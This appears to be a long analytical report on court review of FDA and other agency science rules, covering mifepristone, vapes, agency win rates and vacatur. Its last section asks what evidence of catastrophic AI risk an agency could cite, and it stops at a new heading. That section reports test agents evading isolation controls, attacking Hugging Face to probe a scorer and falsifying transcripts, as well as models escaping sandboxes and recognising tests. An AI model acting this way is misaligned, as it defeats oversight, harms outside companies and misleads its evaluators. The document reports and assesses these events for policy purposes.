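The court faulted FDA for not addressing the combined effect of its 2016 changes. Allowing use later in pregnancy might make complications more common, while requiring fewer visits might make them harder to notice. Studies of each change by itself could miss that interaction. FDA had studies covering several of the changes together but none covering all of them. An earlier Fifth Circuit panel, ruling on an emergency request in April, had treated the lack of such a study as a serious fault in itself. The August panel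 said FDA did not have to run a trial of all the changes at once, but did have to address their combined effect. The August panel's view is easier to reconcile with *Prometheus*, in which the Supreme Court said that agencies have no general duty to commission studies.

The court made two criticisms of FDA's 2021 decision, and *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration* (Duncan, 2026) repeats both. First, FDA had relied heavily on the small number of complications in its reporting database, although it had stopped requiring prescribers to report any except deaths. The manufacturer, Danco, pointed out that it still had to report the complications it knew about, but the judges answered that Danco had no direct contact with patients and could seldom know of any. Second, FDA had cited published studies while admitting that they were "not adequate" on their own to show that sending the drug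 by mail was safe.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing, so it did not consider any of this evidence. The doctors did not prescribe mifepristone, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that wanting to make a drug less available to others does not give anyone standing. Federal conscience laws already protected the doctors from having to treat patients against their beliefs, and their claim that complications would take time from their other patients was too speculative.

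### Louisiana tries again

Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, sued in October 2025 over the 2023 change. It had better evidence of injury than the doctors did. It said pills from other states caused nearly 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, and that its Medicaid programme had paid $92,000 for emergency care for two women with complications.

FDA, now under the Trump administration, did not defend the 2023 decision. When it announced a new safety review in September 2025, it admitted a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier decisions. The trial judge thought Louisiana would probably win, but he left the 2023 rules in place and paused the case while FDA did its review. He said he was "ill-equipped" to judge whether patients needed to see a doctor in person. On 1 May 2026, Duncan and two other Fifth Circuit judges suspended the rules nationwide.

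Duncan called the 2021 reasoning a textbook example of an arbitrary decision, but FDA did not contest that point. He also relied on FDA's admission, though FDA did not say that the drug was dangerous. FDA made the admission under new leadership, more than two years after the 2023 decision, so it was not in the record for that decision.

On 14 May the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the Fifth Circuit's order in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026). The majority gave no reasons. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought mailing the pills was a crime under the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century law. Justice Alito, also dissenting, wrote that the manufacturers had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm.

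### Where the suits stand in December 2026

Patients can still get mifepristone by mail under the 2023 rules, which the Supreme Court's order keeps in force until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any petition for review. A different Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 9 September and doubted that Louisiana had standing. One judge counted six steps between FDA's decision and the state's costs, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone*. No decision had been reported by early December.

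Florida and Texas have brought another suit, which challenges the drug's approval. Ertelt (2026) reported in *Judge Pauses Case to Stop Abortion Pills Until After Election* that Judge Reed O'Connor had paused the case until at least 1 December at FDA's request. Idaho, Kansas and Missouri have a third suit.

Other challengers say FDA has been too strict. In October 2025 a federal judge in Hawaii held that FDA had not adequately justified the restrictions on mifepristone it kept in 2023, such as special certification for prescribers. She left the restrictions in force while FDA reconsidered them. A federal judge in Virginia has since ruled for an abortion provider on similar grounds (Talking Points Memo, *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful*).

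On the same day as Kacsmaryk's order, Judge Thomas Rice in Washington State barred FDA from reducing access in 17 states and the District of Columbia. But in July 2025 he ruled for FDA, rejecting those states' claim that the remaining restrictions were unlawful.

FDA has not reached a conclusion in its own review of mifepristone. The agency told a court in October that it expected to finish a safety study by mid-December and report on it by March 2027, according to ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026). It will decide whether to change the rules only after that. The study searches a database of reported injuries and side effects for "unknown safety concerns". That may reveal an unexpected side effect but may not show whether getting the drug by post is riskier than getting it from a doctor in person, which is what Louisiana disputes. FDA still says that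 mifepristone is safe and effective when people use it as directed.

Both sides distrust the FDA's review of the abortion pill. Health experts warned in June that it could skip established science (Mogensen, 2026, *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*). The Charlotte Lozier Institute has joined a petition demanding broader insurance data and outside experts (IBTimes UK, *Anti-Abortion Group Urges Senate To Delay Trump's FDA Pick*).

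### Flavoured vapes

In the Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), FDA defended its refusal to let two companies sell nicotine liquids in dessert and fruit flavours, which attract teenagers. A company may not sell a new tobacco product unless FDA finds that doing so is appropriate for protecting public health. FDA refused because the companies had not shown that these flavours helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than tobacco-flavoured liquids would.

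The Fifth Circuit had ruled for the companies, 10 to 6, because it thought FDA had changed its requirements without warning. In its view, FDA's guidance had suggested that companies would not need long-term studies, and FDA then rejected applications that lacked them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Alito wrote that the guidance had left the agency room to decide what evidence it needed, and that the refusals were consistent with the guidance.

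The companies had one good complaint, which was that FDA told applicants their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers were critical and then did not read the plans. The justices sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether this mistake made any difference.

### Did judges replace FDA's judgment or expose its mistakes?

The criticism that judges replaced FDA's judgment with their own applies best to Kacsmaryk's order. He suspended FDA's approval of a drug 23 years after the agency granted it, partly because he disagreed with the agency about which precautions patients needed. The government told the Supreme Court that it knew of no earlier case in which a court had overridden FDA's conditions on a drug because of such a disagreement.

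The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the 2021 change is a closer case. For most drugs, doctors report side effects only if they choose to, so FDA often has to judge safety from incomplete reports. It had dropped the special reporting requirement for mifepristone after more than 15 years because it thought the drug's risks were well known. FDA also relied on the reports and the published studies together, so the weakness of the studies alone does not show that its conclusion was unreasonable. But the judges were right that a lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety once doctors no longer have to report. FDA could have estimated how many serious complications would have to go unreported to hide a real increase, and explained why that was unlikely.

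The ruling on the 2016 changes also exposed a gap in FDA's reasoning if the agency had said nothing about the changes' combined effect. The ruling would be harder to defend if FDA's studies of several changes together had already addressed most of the problem, because the judges would have been asking for one more explanation on a technical question.

Plan B is the clearest case of judicial review exposing political interference. Korman could compare FDA's decision with its scientists' advice and its usual practice, so he did not need to judge the drug's safety himself. His 2013 remedy is easier to criticise, because he dictated the result, whereas courts normally send a flawed decision back to the agency, as the Supreme Court did with airbags. He had some excuse, since he had already sent the matter back once and FDA had refused again for similar reasons.

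The Louisiana and Hawaii rulings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the judges were reviewing FDA's explanation, not deciding how safe the drug is. FDA might have explained badly both why it dropped one restriction and why it kept the others. But an agency that loses both kinds of case learns little about what would satisfy a court.

*Wages and White Lion* supports deference, but on a narrower question than the mifepristone cases raise. The companies had the burden of proof, and FDA could reject their applications if their evidence was weak. The justices mostly considered whether FDA had misled the companies, not whether its view of the science was right. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much evidence FDA needs to relax a restriction.

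A case like the one over Plan B could follow if FDA restricts mifepristone in 2027. Alito cited evidence that FDA's leaders had told officials to delay the safety review by at least six months. *Battered by the midterms, abortion foes turn the screws on the GOP* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America urged senators to hold up the confirmation of a new FDA commissioner unless the administration suspended the rules on postal delivery. A challenger could use both facts as Korman used similar evidence in 2009, especially if FDA's leaders again overrule its scientists, though neither fact shows that the study's findings will be wrong.

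## How often do agencies lose, and what happens to the rule?

Federal courts uphold roughly two-thirds of the agency decisions they review, so agencies win more often than the disputes over foam insulation, methylene chloride and mifepristone suggest. But that average is a poor guide to how a new safety rule would fare, because it includes many decisions that are not rules and because agencies write their rules expecting judges to review them. When an agency loses, judges sometimes leave the flawed rule in force while the agency works on a better explanation, and the agency may then keep the rule much as it was.

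### About two-thirds, whatever the test

Pierce, in *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?*, reviewed ten statistical studies and found that courts upheld about two-thirds of agency actions, whichever legal test they applied. David Zaring looked specifically at findings of fact, which challenges to safety rules often dispute. According to Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend each other's work, he examined 226 cases and found that agencies won about 70% of the time under each test, substantial evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious review. He got about 70% again when he added cases from more than a dozen other studies, for a total of 5,081. So the disagreement between Scalia and the Fifth Circuit over which test is stricter seems to make little difference on average, though it could still decide a close case.

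Deference on legal questions seems to affect how often agencies win. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covered 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them, and agencies' success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied *Chevron* deference.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, explains why that gap may be misleading. Judges have some choice about which test to cite. If they cited *Chevron* only when they already agreed with the agency, agencies would win every *Chevron* case even if the doctrine had no effect. Stiglitz therefore looked for rulings on agencies' readings of statutes regardless of which test they cited, using language models, checked against experts' labels, to search about 500,000 published appellate decisions going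 back to 1875. He found no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. He suspects that judges are too busy to redo most agencies' work, and that when they care about a result they can usually reach it under any doctrine.

The early evidence on *Loper Bright* is similar. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a research group that favours stronger regulation, examined lower-court rulings from the first 14 months after the decision and describes an emerging consensus that it has affected outcomes less than expected. The analysis was not limited to science-based rules, and the period it covers ended a year before *East Fork*.

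### Which cases count

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, studied roughly 2,500 appeals-court decisions from before and after *Chevron*. They estimated that challenges to rules made up 9.4% of all challenges to agency action in 1984 and 1985. The rest concerned decisions about particular parties, such as whether to grant a licence. The average loss rate across all these cases is therefore weak evidence of how often agencies lose on major rules.

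Counts limited to one agency can look very different. The Reason Public Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, found that EPA had won only a third of the appeals against its regulatory actions in the D.C. Circuit over seven years, according to edie's *US EPA's low success rate against appeals leads to call for reform*. Counts also depend on what the researcher calls a loss. OSHA defeated all five of industry's challenges to its silica rule but lost to the unions on one point, so a researcher could record that case as a win, a loss or something in between.

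The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, which kept the best-known count of the first Trump administration's cases, found that agencies lost more than three-quarters of them. EPA published its own, much more favourable list. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers* reports that EPA's list included nearly two dozen cases that the institute had left out. Some were duplicates or still pending, and in others EPA had won on procedural grounds. In one, the judges concluded that they could not review EPA's decision to drop a permitting policy, so the decision stood. Bethany Davis Noll, who ran the institute's tracker, said that such rulings do not show whether an agency obeyed the law.

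She is right about that, but EPA's approach is better for predicting whether a rule will survive. The 2024 asbestos ban is in force because no challenger proved standing, and the effect on a company that uses asbestos is the same as if EPA had won on the evidence.

The larger problem is that the rules that reach court are not a random sample. Opponents sue over the rules that cost them most or look weakest, and agencies try not to issue rules they expect courts to strike down. Officials who draft rules think about judges. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a survey in which 128 of these officials said they often had *Chevron* in mind when interpreting statutes and writing rules.

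In *Litigating EPA Rules*, Coglianese and Walters (2020) reviewed fifty years of challenges to EPA and found that the agency reached "a kind of equilibrium" with the courts very early. They attribute this to staff who adapt their rules to manage the risk of litigation. They also dispute the common view that EPA is "besieged by litigation" (Penn Law, *Prof. Coglianese's research debunks myth that EPA is an agency 'besieged by litigation'*, 2020).

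A steady win rate can therefore hide a large effect on regulation. Gersen and Vermeule's count of Supreme Court cases has the same weakness. An agency regulating an unfamiliar danger may lose more often than average because it has not yet learned what judges expect.

### Judges' politics

Outcomes also depend on which judges hear the case. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) found that in cases challenging agency decisions as arbitrary, judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to vote against conservative decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the opposite. In a follow-up, *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, they report that voting is most political when all the judges on a panel are appointees of the same party.

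They think politics influences judges' votes enough to justify softening hard-look review, though they don't claim it dominates them. The Regulatory Review's *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) goes further, arguing that judges now do more harm by striking down policies that merely offend their politics than they would by upholding some truly arbitrary ones.

In a reply to the 2008 study, Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, argued that the setting in which these disagreements appear may not be their cause. He thinks the problem is not new and that *State Farm* provides a more reasonable framework than the study suggests. Stiglitz's work somewhat supports this reply, because if judges who care about a case can reach the result they want under any doctrine, a softer test might not make their votes much less political.

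### Does review slow rulemaking?

Many administrative lawyers believe that demanding courts have made rulemaking slow and rigid, a problem they call ossification. The law professors Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst made an influential version of this argument in their 1990 history of NHTSA. They found that after the agency lost in court in the 1970s, it turned from new safety standards to recalls, which were much easier to defend. OSHA is another common example. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard since 1981. Officials and outside experts blamed strict judicial review, but also changing priorities and the procedures that Congress and presidents had added.

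The political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990, the period in which hard-look review developed. They found little sign of serious or widespread ossification. Their result is good evidence about ordinary rulemaking, but it may not apply to a limit on a carcinogen, which costs industry more and needs much more scientific support. Their data also can't include rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose.

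Close review may improve how an agency analyses science, a benefit that a measure of speed would miss. In a 2015 study, Fisher, Pascual and Wagner read the rulings on scientific challenges to EPA's national air-quality standards. They found that, over time, judges examined the science more closely and EPA developed more rigorous ways of analysing it. They think each change encouraged the other, but acknowledge that these standards are probably a best case. EPA has to review them every five years with help from a standing scientific committee, so it has had many more chances to learn than an agency that issues one major rule in a decade.

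### What a remand changes

When an agency loses, the court usually sends the decision back for it to reconsider, and the agency may reach the same result. A *D.C. Circuit Review* post on *Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes a case in which the Postal Regulatory Commission lost over a pricing formula, readopted the formula with a revised analysis, and won. The post also cites Schuck and Elliott's finding that agencies made major changes after 40% of remands in the 1980s. As a rough illustration, if courts sent back 30 of every 100 challenged decisions and agencies made major changes to 40% of those, challengers would get a major change in 12 of the 100.

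Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as it had before, unless the court gives it a specific order. They expect an agency to move quickly if the president wants the rule and to stall if he doesn't. (Hammond, the critic of "super deference," earlier wrote as Emily Hammond Meazell.)

Their example of an agency responding quickly to a loss is the mercury rule from *Michigan v. EPA*. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA should have considered cost, most of the power companies that had sued asked the D.C. Circuit to leave the rule in place. They had already invested in pollution controls and were recovering the money. The court agreed, and within months EPA issued a new finding that relied on cost data it already had.

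### Cancel the rule or leave it in force?

When judges find a rule unlawful, they normally cancel it, which lawyers call vacatur. The alternative, which the power companies obtained, is remand without vacatur. The usual test for choosing between them comes from *Allied-Signal v. NRC*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision. The NRC had to recover its costs through fees on the companies it licensed. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, said foreign competition kept it from passing the fee on to its customers. The NRC had exempted universities partly for a similar reason, and the court found that the agency had not adequately explained why it treated the company differently.

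The court left the fees in place after considering two factors. One is how serious the flaw is, and therefore how much reason there is to doubt the agency's choice. The other is how much disruption it would cause to cancel a rule that the agency might later restore. The NRC might well be able to justify the fees, and cancelling them would have forced it to refund money it might never recover.

The Fifth Circuit applied this test in *Central and South West Services*, the PCB case from 2000. EPA had tightened its rules on storing old electrical equipment for reuse because some owners were falsely claiming to do so to avoid the cost of disposal. EPA had asked whether it should grant a national exemption, and fifteen comments requested one for electric utilities, but EPA refused without saying why. Judge Davis thought that EPA could probably supply a reason, and that cancelling the rule would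 be disruptive because it also covered junkyards, brokers and repair shops. He left the rule in force and told EPA to explain the refusal.

The same case involved a more serious doubt about the science. EPA had set its clean-up levels using an estimate of PCBs' cancer potency that was twice the upper bound in its own latest assessment. EPA said the difference protected people against other harms it had not yet quantified. Davis did not rule on this explanation or apply the *Allied-Signal* factors to it. EPA was already studying the other harms and did not object to reconsidering, so he sent that part back as well and left it in force meanwhile. General Electric asked for a three-year deadline. Davis refused to set one but said the company could return to court if EPA delayed unduly.

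Such a temporary arrangement can last for years. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit cancelled an EPA rule on power-plant pollution that drifts between states, then changed its mind and left the rule in place until EPA replaced it. The replacement did not take effect until 2015. But cancelling a rule can leave a gap for just as long. Public-interest groups won nearly all their suits against EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants, yet by 2012 EPA had not replaced most of the rules the courts had cancelled.

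### Must a court cancel an unlawful rule?

Judge Randolph, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision on aluminium waste, has argued since the 1990s that remand without vacatur is illegal. The APA says a court "shall" hold unlawful and "set aside" agency action that is arbitrary, and he reads "shall" as an order. He warned in 2007 that agencies treat such a remand as an indefinite reprieve. If cancelling a rule immediately would cause chaos, he thinks the agency should ask the court to delay its ruling.

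Wu and Williams add in *Remand Without Reversal* that the practice lets an agency invent its reasons after the fact, contrary to the principle that judges review the decision the agency actually made.

Defenders of the practice have two main replies. Judge Laurence Silberman, Randolph's colleague, argued in 1994 that a court which cannot follow an agency's reasoning has not yet found the decision unlawful, so it may ask for an explanation first. That argument covers a missing explanation, like EPA's silence about the utilities, but not a rule the court has already found unlawful. The broader reply is that judges have traditionally had discretion over remedies, and the APA expressly preserves their power to deny relief on equitable grounds. Statutes also differ in their wording, since TSCA repeats the command to "set aside", while the Clean Air Act provides only that a court "may reverse"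 EPA's action.

The federal government has more recently argued that the APA does not authorize vacatur, the cancellation of a rule for everyone. On that view, a judge could refuse to apply an unlawful rule to the company that sued, but the agency could keep enforcing it against others.

Supreme Court justices disagree about whether "set aside" means cancel. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, doubted that it does. A year later, in *Corner Post*, Justice Kavanaugh defended the ordinary practice of cancelling the rule. He pointed out that people are often harmed by a rule that regulates someone else, such as a factory's neighbours when a pollution limit is too weak, and that an order protecting only the parties from enforcement would not help them.

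In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court sharply limited judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but a footnote left open whether the APA authorises courts to vacate (cancel) rules. Lower courts have continued to do so, as the Fifth Circuit did in *East Fork*.

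## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk could an agency put on the record?

By December 2026, an agency that wanted to regulate frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) could document a serious hacking incident, many tests and several warnings from the companies that build the models, but no catastrophe caused by AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agency would have to infer the possibility of harm that large from much smaller events. Most of the evidence concerns two dangers: AI systems may do harmful things nobody told them to do, and they may help people make biological weapons.

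### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident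 and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human directed them.

This incident is probably the best evidence an agency has, because it happened to a real company and OpenAI accepts the main facts. It shows that AI agents can get past technical controls, coordinate and attack outsiders without instructions to do so. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But the incident does not show that agents were trying to hurt people or could do damage on a catastrophic scale.

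A company challenging the rule would start by citing Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis and whom Fortune (2026) quotes as saying that the agent in the Hugging Face breach "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards for the tests, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is a good argument against new limits on products that already have those guardrails, but a poor one against requiring similar protection inside laboratories, where the attack began. Some OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

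The challenger could also attack the investigation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

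An agency could not adopt findings made this way without checking them. The law professor Cary Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that an agency relying on an AI tool has to validate it. The agency could have people check a random sample of transcripts, then publish how often the AI had misread them. It would also want to know whether particular training had caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating that question could take weeks or months.

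Anthropic, a rival developer that makes Claude, has disclosed hacking incidents of its own. A video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes one of them as the fourth of its kind. Repeated incidents at two companies are harder to dismiss as one laboratory's mistake. The agency would still need the details of each, because incidents that look alike may have different causes.

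### Tests of behaviour and skill

Anthropic has tested for similar behaviour by giving its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

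An agency could cite these results to show that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, and a challenger could cite them to show that the developer had cut the problem by more than 90% without a federal rule. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the models recognising a test, and the percentages alone cannot show how much.

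Meanwhile the models keep getting more skilled. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. This skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, and Mozilla uses the model to find and fix flaws in Firefox. An agency forecasting growing danger would therefore have to account for rising skill, a rate of misbehaviour that seems to be falling, and better defences. If it projected only the rising skill, it would risk the criticism EPA received when its forecasts of fuel use ignored contrary data.

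Independent test results would help, because a developer has an interest in how its own tests come out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. An agency could ask all three for their methods and results, since the fact that they ran tests is not in itself evidence of danger or safety.

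### 153 novices in a laboratory

The most rigorous study on biological weapons risk found no clear effect of access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

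A challenger would, with good reason, lead its brief with this trial. It measured what people could do at a laboratory bench, whereas most other tests measure answers on a screen. The models ran without safety filters. Participants with AI used it heavily, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

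But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The studies of formaldehyde workers in *Gulf South* had the same weakness. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

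The trial's conditions could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a novice could do all this alone. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

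In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, joining pieces of DNA (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical step could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of 21%. The researchers also found that the AI had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

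This weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will protect the public however good the models become, but it does not prove that a new trial would find a large effect. The people who chose wrongly may have been less capable than those who chose correctly, and might have failed at the bench anyway.

Other studies give mixed evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and some experts, on computer-based biology tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave current models 20 real decisions about which experiment to run next, and the best model met only about 41% of the criteria. That study comes from a small company and ran each model once per task, but it suggests that even the newest models lack some of the judgment that laboratory work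 requires.

### Warnings from the developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and their admissions could serve as evidence. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). An agency would cite the filing itself. Anthropic also said in September that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported.

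Companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products, so these statements deserve some weight. But a company offering shares lists nearly every conceivable risk to protect itself from later lawsuits. The second statement describes what the scientists' work could have supported, not an actual weapon, and a challenger would add that Anthropic stopped the scientists without a federal rule.

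Anthropic's formal assessments are more detailed and less alarming. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses certain capability thresholds, one of which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. In a recent exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one group said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed that conclusion.

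He disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making this research about 1.9 times faster inside the company, and perhaps up to three times faster. The estimate was for a different model from Mythos 5.2, but he considers the two close in ability.

Anthropic also sets these thresholds itself and can change them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in the report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run its contractors' conversations with Claude, 133 million exchanges in all, for 11 months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, and it downgraded its February verdict as a result. An agency that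 had relied on that verdict would have had to reopen the question, so agencies need enough of the underlying data to reach their own conclusions.

### Forecasts

An agency that lacks data can ask experts for estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, a 0.005% chance would mean 5 expected deaths and a 1% chance would mean 1,000.

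The 0.3% covers every human cause, including laboratory accidents, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI. The survey came closer to estimating that risk by asking forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median forecast under that assumption rose to 0.7%, which suggests that they see a fairly weak link between laboratory skill and catastrophe.

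The same forecasters had predicted the result of the novice trial, and most got it wrong. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the virologists, who know the most about this work, predicted 40%. A challenger would ask why a court should trust their much harder forecast of an epidemic. The agency could answer that many of the forecasters revised their estimates when they saw the evidence. Of the 65 who took a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimates of an outbreak and nine raised them, and the range of answers narrowed.

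An agency could also use large scientific reviews, as EPA did for its finding on greenhouse gases. Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on both the importance of the biological risk and the lack of research on whether high test scores lead to skill in a laboratory. Individual warnings carry less weight. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but presented this as a personal view.

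### From small events to a catastrophe

OSHA extrapolated from high doses of benzene to low ones, but an agency regulating AI would have to extrapolate from minor harm to a disaster of a different kind. No dose-response curve connects the two. For an AI-assisted biological attack to become a disaster, a model would have to give good advice, someone with bad intentions would have to turn that advice into successful laboratory work and then make and release a dangerous pathogen, and the disease would have to spread before the authorities contained it. There is solid evidence that models can give good advice, but mixed evidence that people can turn it into successful laboratory work. The studies above did not test the later steps.

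Small disagreements about the probability of each step compound. If each of four steps had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.01%. This may partly explain why informed people give such different forecasts.

Safety cases are one way to organise such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and companies already write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts:

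- The scope describes the system, who can use it and under what conditions.
- The objectives define "safe enough". Their example is a chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The arguments break the main claim into smaller ones. A developer might argue, for example, that a model cannot do any of the things a disaster would require.
- The evidence supports each of the smaller claims with tests, expert reviews and forecasts.

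Anthropic's August report takes a similar form. It makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. It also lists ways the claims could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An agency could use the same structure to argue for risk rather than safety, setting out each step towards a catastrophe with the evidence for and against it. Judges could then see which steps rest on data and which on judgment.

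A developer whose safety case claims to meet the objective of a 1 in 10 million chance a year is mostly relying on judgment, because no test could confirm a chance that low. Critics say safety cases create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write or check, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence of how well safety cases work. Using a safety case also means presuming that a system is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. *Benzene* placed the opposite burden on OSHA, so an agency could not assume that a gap in a developer's safety case proves a risk.

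### Secret data and short-lived models

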